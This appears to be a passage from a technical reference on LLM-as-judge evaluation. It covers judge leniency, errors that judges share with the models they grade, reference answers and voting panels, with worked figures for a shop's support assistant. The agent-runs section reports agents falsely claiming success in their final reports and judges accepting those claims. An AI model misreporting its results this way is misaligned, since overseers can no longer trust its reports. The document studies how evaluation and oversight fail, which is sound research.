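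$$\text{reported} = (1 - \text{TNR}) + (\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1) \times p$$

With the shop's judge, this becomes $0.60 + 0.35p$. An assistant that got every reply wrong would still score 60%, and each 10-point increase in the true pass rate raises the reported rate by only 3.5 points.

| True pass rate | Reported pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.3% | −1.8 points |
| 90% | 91.5% | +1.5 points |
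| 70% | 84.5% | +14.5 points |
| 50% | 77.5% | +27.5 points |
| 30% | 70.5% | +40.5 points |

The inflation grows as the assistant gets worse, because there are more bad replies for the judge to pass. When the true pass rate is above about 92%, the judge fails more good replies than it passes bad ones, so the reported rate is slightly too low.

Leniency also shrinks the measured differences between systems. Two assistants with true pass rates of 70% and 50% are 20 points apart, but their pass rates under this judge are only 7 points apart. The engineers would need about five times as many replies to detect the smaller difference with the same confidence.

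The table assumes that the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same whichever assistant it grades. But the TNR may be lower for a strong assistant than for a weak one, because a strong assistant's mistakes may be subtler and harder for the judge to catch. A team that has measured the TNR on one system should measure it again after a large change in that system's quality.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

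*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for 14 LLM judges. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students to help them fix their mistakes. The models then judged one another's feedback, line by line, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 feedback items from six of the models and found 7.6% of them invalid.

Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback (TPR) but failed less than 25% of the invalid feedback (TNR). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Because the sample contains so little invalid feedback, leniency raises the score only slightly. With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the measured pass rate would be 94.4% when the true rate is 92.5%. At the shop's true rate of 70%, the same judge would produce a measured rate of almost 90%.

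The largest error by any single judge was an underestimate. The judges' estimates of how much of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The human figure was 92.8%, so the lowest estimate was 17.6 points too low. The judges do overestimate on average, as Jain and colleagues say, but a team that uses one judge can't assume that its score is too high.

They then required a majority of the 14 judges to pass a piece of feedback, and the worst error across the six labelled models was 14.8 points. Much of that error arose because about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match the requested format, and the majority rule in effect counted them against the feedback. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the worst error fell to 4.8 points.

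A "minority veto", which fails an item if at least four judges fail it, reduced the worst error to 2.8 points and was less affected by missing verdicts. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the team's summary of the project, compares this with 14.8 points for the majority vote, but the fair comparison is with the majority vote's 4.8 points on repaired data.

Even with the veto, the TNR was only 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for the majority, partly because the judges often missed the same mistakes. The pass rates were nearly right because errors in opposite directions cancelled. At a true pass rate of 92.5%, the veto's TNR of 30.9% adds about 5.2 points to the reported rate by passing bad feedback, and its TPR of 95.5% removes about 4.2 points by rejecting good feedback. Nearly two thirds of the items the veto rejected were therefore valid. If the TNR and TPR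 stayed the same for a model whose feedback was only 70% valid, the veto would overstate its pass rate by almost 18 points.

The last method in the study is a regression based on the pass-rate equation. Each of the 14 judges graded 14 models, which gives a table of 196 reported pass rates. The regression finds the 14 true pass rates and the 28 judge rates (a TPR and a TNR for each judge) that best reproduce the table. This fails on its own, with errors of up to 15.8 points, because high true pass rates can explain the table as well as lenient judges can. Jain and colleagues therefore penalised solutions that differed from the human labels, and gave errors in the TNR ten times the weight of errors in the TPR.

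With human labels for one model's feedback, the regression was about as accurate as the veto. With labels for five, its worst error averaged 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. The study's claim of a twofold improvement somewhat overstates the gain, because the veto's figure is the worst error across six models, while fitting the regression on five models left only one for testing. The regression also assumes that each judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every graded model. For a single judge with measured error rates, a team can solve the equation for the true pass rate directly.

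The newest judges in the study date from the first half of 2025, and all the evidence comes from one task.

### Olympiad and university proofs

Proofs are a harder test for a judge, because a single false step can invalidate an otherwise sound proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Two former olympiad competitors graded the proofs for each problem, and the six problems were worth 42 points in total. The researchers then had three LLMs grade the same proofs, giving each LLM the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof.

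| | Average total, all eleven models | Four best models by human score | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 4.6 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 9.4 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| o3-mini | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.1 |

People scored their four top-rated models 8.5 points above the rest, while o3-mini scored the same four less than 2 points above the rest. o3-mini also ranked the models differently. It gave QwQ 23.8 points, its highest total for any model, while people gave QwQ 1.2. A very lenient judge can therefore distort results more than the equation suggests, because its errors may depend on how a model writes. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ benefited from writing simpler solutions, which are easier for a judge to follow.

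Later judges are better but still lenient. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark, and passed 67.7%. Of the proofs the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%, the lowest rate among seven judges, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Asking the judges for a pass or fail instead of a score didn't change the pattern.

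DeepSeek-V3 reported a pass rate of 72.2%, the closest to the experts' figure, and Gonzalez and colleagues single it out for this. The pass-rate equation explains the match. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the bad proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones, which gives

$$0.877 \times 0.677 + 0.396 \times 0.323 = 0.722$$

GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of the proofs, which implies that it failed about 8.7% of the good ones. It was therefore more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on both good and bad proofs, although its pass rate was further from the true rate.

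In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the same olympiad problems that Petrov and colleagues used, to make 48 proofs with known faults. Two human annotators' grades differed by 0.62 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, but neither annotator was clearly more generous (the net difference was 0.08 points). Given the reference solution and the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro awarded 1.38 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B awarded 1.81 too many and Kimi K2.5 awarded 2.15 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash awarded 0.62 points too few. These are majority grades over 16 attempts, so random variation doesn't explain the differences.

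In *RefGrader* (2025), a judge grading in a single step tended to give too many points to proofs worth 0 to 4 out of 7, but graded those worth 5 or more much more accurately. An average error across all proofs hides this difference, as does overall agreement.

### Agent runs

An agent can claim success in its final report when the state of the software it was operating shows that the task failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success and finds it at rates between 13% and 89%, depending on the model. LLM judges often accept the claim. Simple classifiers that count words detected false success more reliably than the judges did within each of the two benchmarks tested.

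*ARE* (2025), which presents a platform for testing agents, compared an LLM judge with human labels on 450 runs, each marked as a success or a failure. The judge, which had the agent's actions and the criteria in its prompt, agreed with the labels 72% of the time. It passed 83% of the successful runs, but only 53% of the runs it passed had succeeded. Together, these figures imply that it passed about a third of the failed runs. The platform's own verifier, which makes more specific comparisons with a known correct sequence of actions, agreed with the labels on 98% of runs.

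In *OpenComputer* (2026), an LLM judge and a program that reads the state of the software checked the same 120 runs against the same checklists. The program matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge matched it on 95. The judge agreed with humans more often on individual checklist items (92.2%, compared with 97.3% for the program), but a task with many items gives it many chances to make a mistake. *OpenComputer* attributes many of the judge's errors to runs that look right on the screen although the underlying file or setting is wrong, but it doesn't report how many errors were bad runs passed and how many were good runs failed.

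Some judges do well on this kind of near-miss. *AgentSynth* (2025) starts from successful runs and alters the result slightly, for example by saving a file under almost the right name. Its judge accepted 12% of these planted failures, but 94% of runs with harmless changes. Planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones, though, because they include only errors that someone thought of.

Human labels can also be too lenient. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a public set of labelled agent runs, and found that 8 runs labelled as successes were failures. In one, the agent was supposed to find a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile one. A judge scored against these labels would lose points for correctly failing such a run and gain points for passing it.

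### Judges that are harsher than people

In some tests, the judge fails good outputs more often than it passes bad ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge and the people both had the official answer to each question. The judge passed 85% of the answers that people called correct and only 3% of those they called incorrect. Its overall pass rate was 62.1%, compared with 72.0% for the people. Most of its errors were on answers that were accurate but left out some detail.

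The direction of the error can also change within one study. In *QEDBENCH*, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the low scores to the judges expecting proofs to write out standard steps that experts let go unstated.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, found that a judge's severity changes with the benchmark. Five models answered and graded both MT-bench and MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental-health conversations. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-bench, with an average score of 9.0 out of 10, compared with 8.2 across all five judges. Zhu and colleagues describe it as one of the harshest on MindEval, but their published averages support a weaker claim. Its mean score there was 3.45 out of 5, slightly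 below the five-judge average of 3.62, and two other judges were harsher. Even so, Gemini was clearly lenient relative to the panel on MT-bench and not on MindEval.

Zhu and colleagues had no human labels, so "lenient" here means more generous than the other judges. All five judges could be too generous on both benchmarks. Their method, CyclicJudge, assigns judges to questions in rotation so that each grades an equal share. This cancels the differences in severity between judges, but not any leniency they all share. It takes no more verdicts than using one judge throughout. With five verdicts per MT-bench question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of simulated evaluations, and rotation reduced this to 20%.

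Their data also contain a clear case of score compression. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged the five models on MT-bench, their average scores were within 0.15 points of one another, although other judges put them up to 2.7 points apart.

### How general leniency is

The last column of this table is TPR + TNR − 1, the share of the true difference between two systems' pass rates that remains in the reported pass rates. Some of the rates in the table are calculated from other published figures.

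| Source | Outputs and judge | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Share of difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Programming feedback, typical judge | over 96% | over 75% | about 0.2 |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | University proofs, Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | University proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38% | 0.53 |
| *ARE* | Agent runs, plain LLM judge | 83% | 33% | 0.50 |
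| *AgentSynth* | Agent runs with planted changes | 94% | 12% | 0.82 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Legal answers, with official answer | 85% | 3% | 0.82 |

False-pass rates range from 3% to over 75%, so the rate from one study can't be used to estimate the rate for another task. The high rates come from long or technical outputs that are mostly sound and have faults that take expertise to find. The lowest comes from short answers that the judge could compare with an official one. This suggests that LLM judges' leniency varies by task and is common where errors are hard to find. But the studies use different models, so the table can't separate the effect of the task from that of the judge.

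A support reply is short, and the judge can check it against a written policy, so the shop's case is closer to the legal example than to the proofs. Some of the judge's leniency may come from a prompt that leaves out that policy, as the first prompts in this reference did. The engineers still have to measure how often the judge passes their own bad replies.

### Why judges pass bad outputs

Many researchers suspect that training makes judges lenient. People rate agreeable answers highly, developers train models on those ratings, and the habit of agreeing may carry over to judging. Jain and colleagues use the term "agreeableness bias" to mean a high TPR combined with a low TNR, and they don't test what causes it. A general habit of agreeing may contribute, but it doesn't easily explain judges that are harsh in complex analysis and lenient in combinatorics. How much it contributes must depend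 on the task.

There is better evidence that judges mistake fluent writing for correct content. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a judge that had a reference solution and marking scheme with one that had neither. Of the 20 proofs on which their scores differed most, 16 were polished but wrong. Confident closing messages from agents seem to mislead judges in the same way. In *QEDBENCH*, two of the judges gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were about 0.16, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in their scores.

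A vague criterion such as "the reply is helpful" lets a judge accept anything plausible. But vague criteria can't be the main cause of the leniency in the proof studies. Petrov and colleagues gave the judges a marking scheme for each problem, and *QEDBENCH* used rubrics that experts had revised until the rubrics matched their own standards, yet the judges in both studies were still lenient.

The same studies show that a missing reference answer can't fully explain judges' leniency, since the judges in *Proof or Bluff?* had a verified solution. Ospanov and colleagues even found cases where removing the reference made a judge less generous. On proofs with model-written errors, Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode off, gave 1.54 points too many with the reference and marking scheme and 3.40 too few without them. Its grades without them also had no useful relation to the correct grades, so being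 stricter did not make it a better judge.

### Reference answers, harder questions and stricter rules

Any change that makes a judge fail more bad outputs can also make it fail more good ones, so a team has to measure both the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR) before and after every change.

Giving the judge a reference answer has the best record of improving its grading. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, the judge without a reference or marking scheme gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. The judge with both also gave strong proofs 0.8 points more than the judge with neither, so the extra material improved the grading of both weak and strong proofs. Across Ospanov and colleagues' judges, a reference solution raised agreement with experts on average, but some small models did worse with one because they failed to follow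 it.

However, a judge given a reference may treat it as a list of required content. This probably happened in *Beyond Case Law*, where the judge failed 15% of the correct answers, many for leaving something out. The best judge in the math-proof study also sometimes marked a long argument as unproven because of a mislabelled point or a trivial missing step. The shop's prompt should list the parts of the senior agent's answer that a reply has to include.

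Evidence that the graded model didn't write is useful for the same reason as a reference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that a judge adds most when it reads such evidence. If the assistant writes "I have refunded £42.50", a judge can't tell from the reply alone whether the refund was made, but it can if it also has the payment record.

Another idea is to make the judge look for faults before it decides. Ospanov and colleagues tested a similar method, MABGrader, in which a model writes a case for every grade from 0 to 7, so it has to argue for failure as well as success. The same model then rates how fair the cases are over 16 rounds, giving more rounds to the grades that look most promising.

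| Average error in points, out of 7 | Majority of 16 ordinary grades | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −0.60 |

Three of the judges became much less generous, and one of those became too harsh. Large errors in both directions can also average out to near zero. Kimi's root-mean-square error, for example, fell only from 3.05 to 2.65 points. The method can be used only where a reference solution exists.

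Strict instructions are easier to add but less well tested. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B grade short explanations by four models on nine criteria. His prompt already asked for very critical evaluations, and he then added three lines telling the judge to act as a "harsh but fair" evaluator. Scores fell and spread out. The mean coherence score dropped from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5 for GPT-OSS's own explanations and by about half a point or less for the other models'. Relevance stayed at 5.00 for nearly every model. Overton prefers the harsh prompt because it draws sharper distinctions, but he had no human labels, so the lower scores could be false rejections.

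In *QEDBENCH*, a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without proof lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with experts only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that rewording the rubric has little effect. But the experts had graded by the more permissive rubric, so a judge that followed the strict one perfectly would also have given grades further from theirs.

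A team that uses several judges can pass fewer bad outputs by requiring all of them to agree, though it may also reject more good ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs using a reference solution. People passed 341 of the proofs. A majority vote of the models passed 311 of these good proofs and 107 bad ones, while a unanimous vote passed 265 good proofs and 45 bad ones.

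That trade-off depends on how many outputs are good. If 700 of the 1,000 proofs had been good and the error rates had stayed the same, requiring unanimity would have caught about 28 more bad proofs and rejected about 95 more good ones. This may be worthwhile if a false pass is dangerous, but it would make an ordinary product test less accurate.

The shop faces the same choice if a stricter prompt raises the judge's TNR from 40% to 60% but lowers its TPR from 95% to 85%. The judge would then pass 24 bad replies instead of 36 and fail 21 good ones instead of 7. The reported pass rate would fall from 84.5% to 71.5%, close to the true 70%, even though the judge would make 45 errors instead of 43. The stricter prompt is somewhat better for comparing versions of the assistant, because it preserves 45% of a true difference instead of 35%. It is worse for deciding which individual replies to send,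 unless sending a bad reply is worse for the shop than rejecting a good one.

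## Errors the judge shares with the models it grades

A stricter prompt or a second judge helps only if it catches bad replies that the first judge passed. Often it catches few of them, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's AI assistant whether she can return shoes she bought in the sale 20 days ago. She can't, because sale items have a 14-day limit. The assistant's prompt doesn't contain that rule, and a 30-day limit is common in the web text it was trained on, so it replies, "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery." The judge has to decide whether the reply states the shop's policy correctly, but its prompt doesn't contain the policy either. It was trained on much the same text, so it also accepts the 30-day limit and passes the reply. Running the judge again will probably give the same verdict.

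The two models can also skip the same step. Suppose another customer paid £46.45, including £3.95 for postage, which the shop doesn't refund. The assistant copies the total from the order and promises a refund of £46.45 instead of £42.50. The judge has the order record and the refund policy, but it doesn't subtract the postage either. It finds £46.45 in the record and passes the reply.

Self-preference differs from a shared error because it depends on who wrote the output. A judge with self-preference favors its own output even when another is equally good. A judge makes a shared error because of what the output says, so it would pass the 30-day reply even if a new employee had typed it. Replacing the judge with another company's model may therefore remove self-preference but leave the shared error in place.

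### Counting shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

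Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to find which pairs of models overlap most. Models from the same developer overlapped more, by 2 points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared base architecture added another 8. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different developers. They estimate that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rising to 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the estimate rises from 40% to 45%.

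A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

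$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the average chance, over all questions, that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each model gives the options. $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities the models give the correct option, which are close to their accuracies, and $m$ is the number of options per question. $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected if two models with those accuracies made unrelated mistakes. With ten options and two models that are each 80% accurate, $c_{exp}$ is $0.64 + 0.04/9 = 0.644$. If the models agree on 75% of questions, CAPA is 0.30.

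Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets. They took their data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard as Kim and colleagues, so the two studies are only partly independent. But Kim and colleagues also found the trend on HELM and in a task in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions.

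Two test-takers with no connection can share more mistakes than either baseline assumes. Exam writers design some wrong answers to be tempting, so two people who had never met could both choose them. Some questions are also harder than others for everyone, which raises CAPA above zero for almost any two test-takers. Goel and colleagues found that overlap was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend with accuracy. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of it. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong for the same answer, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak one's.

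### How shared mistakes change scores

To see what overlap does to an evaluation, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A graded model then gains a point when it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and loses one when it is right and the judge is wrong:

$$\text{judged score} - \text{true score} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

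Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 5 of the 20 that the judge gets wrong, so both are wrong on 15. If they chose the same wrong answer on a third of those 15, the model would gain 5 points for shared errors and lose 5 for correct answers the judge rejects, leaving its score at the correct 60. At the 60% rate of shared wrong answers measured on Helm, it gains 9, still loses 5 and scores 64. A stronger model that answers 90 correctly, including 14 of the judge's 20 failures, gains about 4 points, loses 14 and scores about 80. A perfect model would also score 80. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family, and too little to more accurate ones.

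Goel and colleagues also tested actual verdicts, because real judges don't simply check answers against their own. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions as correct or wrong, without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the pairs, judges passed more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held when the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge.

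These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. Still, a judge's TNR evidently depends on which model wrote the outputs. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors separately for each model it grades. If the shop moves its assistant to a new model, the TNR of 40% may no longer apply, even if the new assistant is as good as the old one.

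### Evidence from 2026

Both of those studies used models from 2025 or earlier. A newer paper by Rao and Callison-Burch, "... Wrong in the Same Places", compares LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One might expect a decision model to make different mistakes from a judge that reasons in words before it answers.

The researchers selected the 12 most confident wrong verdicts by Jev, a decision model, on each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 in all. Three inexpensive LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had graded the same items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected figure was 50%, based on how often each judge gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline already accounts for judges that are all a little too harsh. The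 companies' more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, repeated 95% of Jev's errors. With a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the inexpensive judges repeated 87% of the errors and the expensive ones 80%, against about 48% expected in both cases.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible verdicts. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges' rubrics may also have left out conventions the raters followed. Rao and Callison-Burch can't separate these explanations from shared training, which is plausible because the code Perplexity released for training the Decider uses labels from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges.

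The study supports the earlier finding that errors overlap across developers. It doesn't support the finding that overlap grows with capability, since the expensive models repeated slightly fewer errors than the cheap ones. But this is weak evidence against the trend, because two of the three expensive models are older than their cheap counterparts. The study measured overlap between judges, so it shows that a second judge will miss much of what the first one missed, but not how often a judge misses the mistakes of the model it grades.

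A judge and the model it grades might also share an idea of what a good assistant is like. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026) compared the models' self-reports with ratings of their replies by LLM judges and people. Each model filled in a questionnaire about its own behaviour 30 times. Three LLM judges then rated 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of those replies. No judge rated models from its own developer.

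The models' descriptions of their own "responsiveness", a broad trait covering adapting to the user and engaging with the request, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. If training gives models a standard picture of the helpful assistant, they may use it both to describe themselves and to rate replies as judges.

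The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras, who calls the pattern suggestive, didn't correct for measuring five traits. If there were no real difference on any of them, five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. On verbosity, the correlation was instead higher with the human ratings (0.40) than with the judges' (0.20). But the design is worth repeating with more models, because comparing judges with one another can't reveal a bias they all share.

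### Grading questions the judge can't answer

A judge that shares the graded model's false beliefs should do worst on questions it would answer wrongly. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three human annotators marked each answer against the reference answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those it had got right from those it had got wrong.

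The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts when the judge marked one answer at a time as correct or incorrect.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | With human reference | Questions it answered wrongly: no reference | With human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
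| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, all five judges did little better than chance at grading questions they couldn't answer themselves. A correct reference raised their kappas on these questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. Comparing kappas with and without a reference on the same questions is safer than comparing the questions judges could answer with those they couldn't, because the two groups have different shares of correct answers. The gains from adding a reference exceed the sampling error. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more closely when given a reference than GPT-4o did without one.

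Reference answers have to be correct. Zheng and colleagues reduced GPT-4's mistakes on maths questions by having it write its own reference answers first, but Krumdick and colleagues found that this works only on questions the judge can answer. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, using its own reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the 40 MT-bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

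A further test used human references edited so that the final answer was wrong. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.21 with the wrong reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the correct one. The judges mostly failed good answers for disagreeing with the wrong reference. References that GPT-4o had written and people had verified brought kappa to 0.61, so a team can save time by having a model draft its references, as long as somebody checks them.

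The judges in this study are from 2024, and current models would answer most of these questions correctly. The problem now arises on harder questions, and it is worst for a team testing a new model stronger than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

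### When checking is easier than answering

The opposing argument is that a judge can recognise a bad output without being able to produce a good one, just as a person who can't cook can tell that a dish is burnt. Goel and colleagues accept that oversight by models has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

The argument works best when the judge has the material it needs for the check. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges, which differed at least tenfold in price, grade the same texts with and without the source that the graded model had worked from. On a set of factual claims, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the TNR) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without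 it. In one example, a model had written that the retrieved passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

Checking a text against a source doesn't always require an LLM. Kumar and colleagues used a small model that decides only whether one statement follows from another. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it was close to guessing on summaries, which rephrase their source heavily, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522.

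With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. This suggests that the shop could give the judge the paragraph on sale items instead of the full terms and conditions. Kumar and colleagues work for a company and report that most of their numerical predictions failed, but the effect of providing the source is large and appears with all three judges.

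They also found that a reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, giving the judge the article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. An article has many good summaries, and a judge that compares an output with only one of them may count legitimate differences as errors. The shop's judge can safely use a reference for the refund amount, but it should use the criteria for the tone or structure of a reply.

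Checking an answer is no easier than writing it when the judge has to supply the knowledge itself. To confirm that a battle took place in 1415 without looking it up, a judge has to know the date, just as the writer did. In a long argument, by contrast, each step may be easy to check once someone questions it, but a judge that reasons like the writer is likely to overlook the same gaps. This may partly explain why judges graded faulty olympiad proofs generously even when they had a verified solution.

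The shop's two wrong replies differ in the same way. With the policy in the prompt, the judge can catch the 30-day mistake by comparing two numbers. The postage mistake is easy to catch only if the judge subtracts the postage, so there is good reason for the criterion to state the £42.50.

### Voting with three judges

A panel seems an obvious remedy for one judge's blind spots. Suppose that the shop uses three judges, each of which passes 60% of bad replies and 95% of good ones, and that on replies of the same quality their errors are independent. If one judge passes a share $q$ of some kind of reply, a majority vote passes

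$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

For bad replies, this is $0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$, so the majority passes 64.8% of them, more than any single judge does. The result is larger than $q$ whenever $q$ is between one half and one, so voting strengthens whatever the judges usually do. Here they usually pass replies, whether good or bad.

The shop could instead fail a reply if any judge objects. A bad reply then passes only if all three judges pass it, which happens $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ of the time. But a good reply also needs three passes, so the panel rejects $1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$ of good replies.

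If all three judges make identical errors, every voting rule gives the same result as a single judge. Real panels fall somewhere between identical and independent errors. In the middle rows of this table, the three judges always agree on half of the replies and err independently on the rest.

| Judges' errors | Rule | Bad replies passed | Good replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Majority vote | 64.8% | 0.7% |
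| Independent | Any objection fails | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| Half shared | Majority vote | 62.4% | 2.9% |
| Half shared | Any objection fails | 40.8% | 9.6% |
| Identical | Either | 60% | 5% |

The shop's true pass rate is 70%, with 140 good replies and 60 bad ones, but a single judge passes 84.5%. Three independent judges would pass 88.9% by majority vote, or 66.5% if one rejection is enough to fail a reply. The one-rejection rule would also preserve 64% of a true difference between two assistants, compared with about 35% for a single judge or a majority vote. Most of that advantage depends on the judges making independent errors, and the 64% falls to 50% if half their errors are shared.

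*DAFE* (2025) describes a cheaper way to vote, in which two judges grade every output and a third grades only the ones they disagree on. When the first two agree, a third vote couldn't change the majority, so the final verdicts are the same as in a three-judge majority vote, and just as lenient. If the judges' errors were independent, the shop would pay for about 442 verdicts on its 200 replies instead of 600.

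Before paying for a panel, the engineers can estimate how independent two judges are by running the second one on the 60 bad replies. If each judge passes 36 of them, the number that both pass will be about 22 when their errors are independent and 36 when their errors are identical. The sampling error is about 4 replies, so 60 bad replies are enough to tell these two extremes apart.

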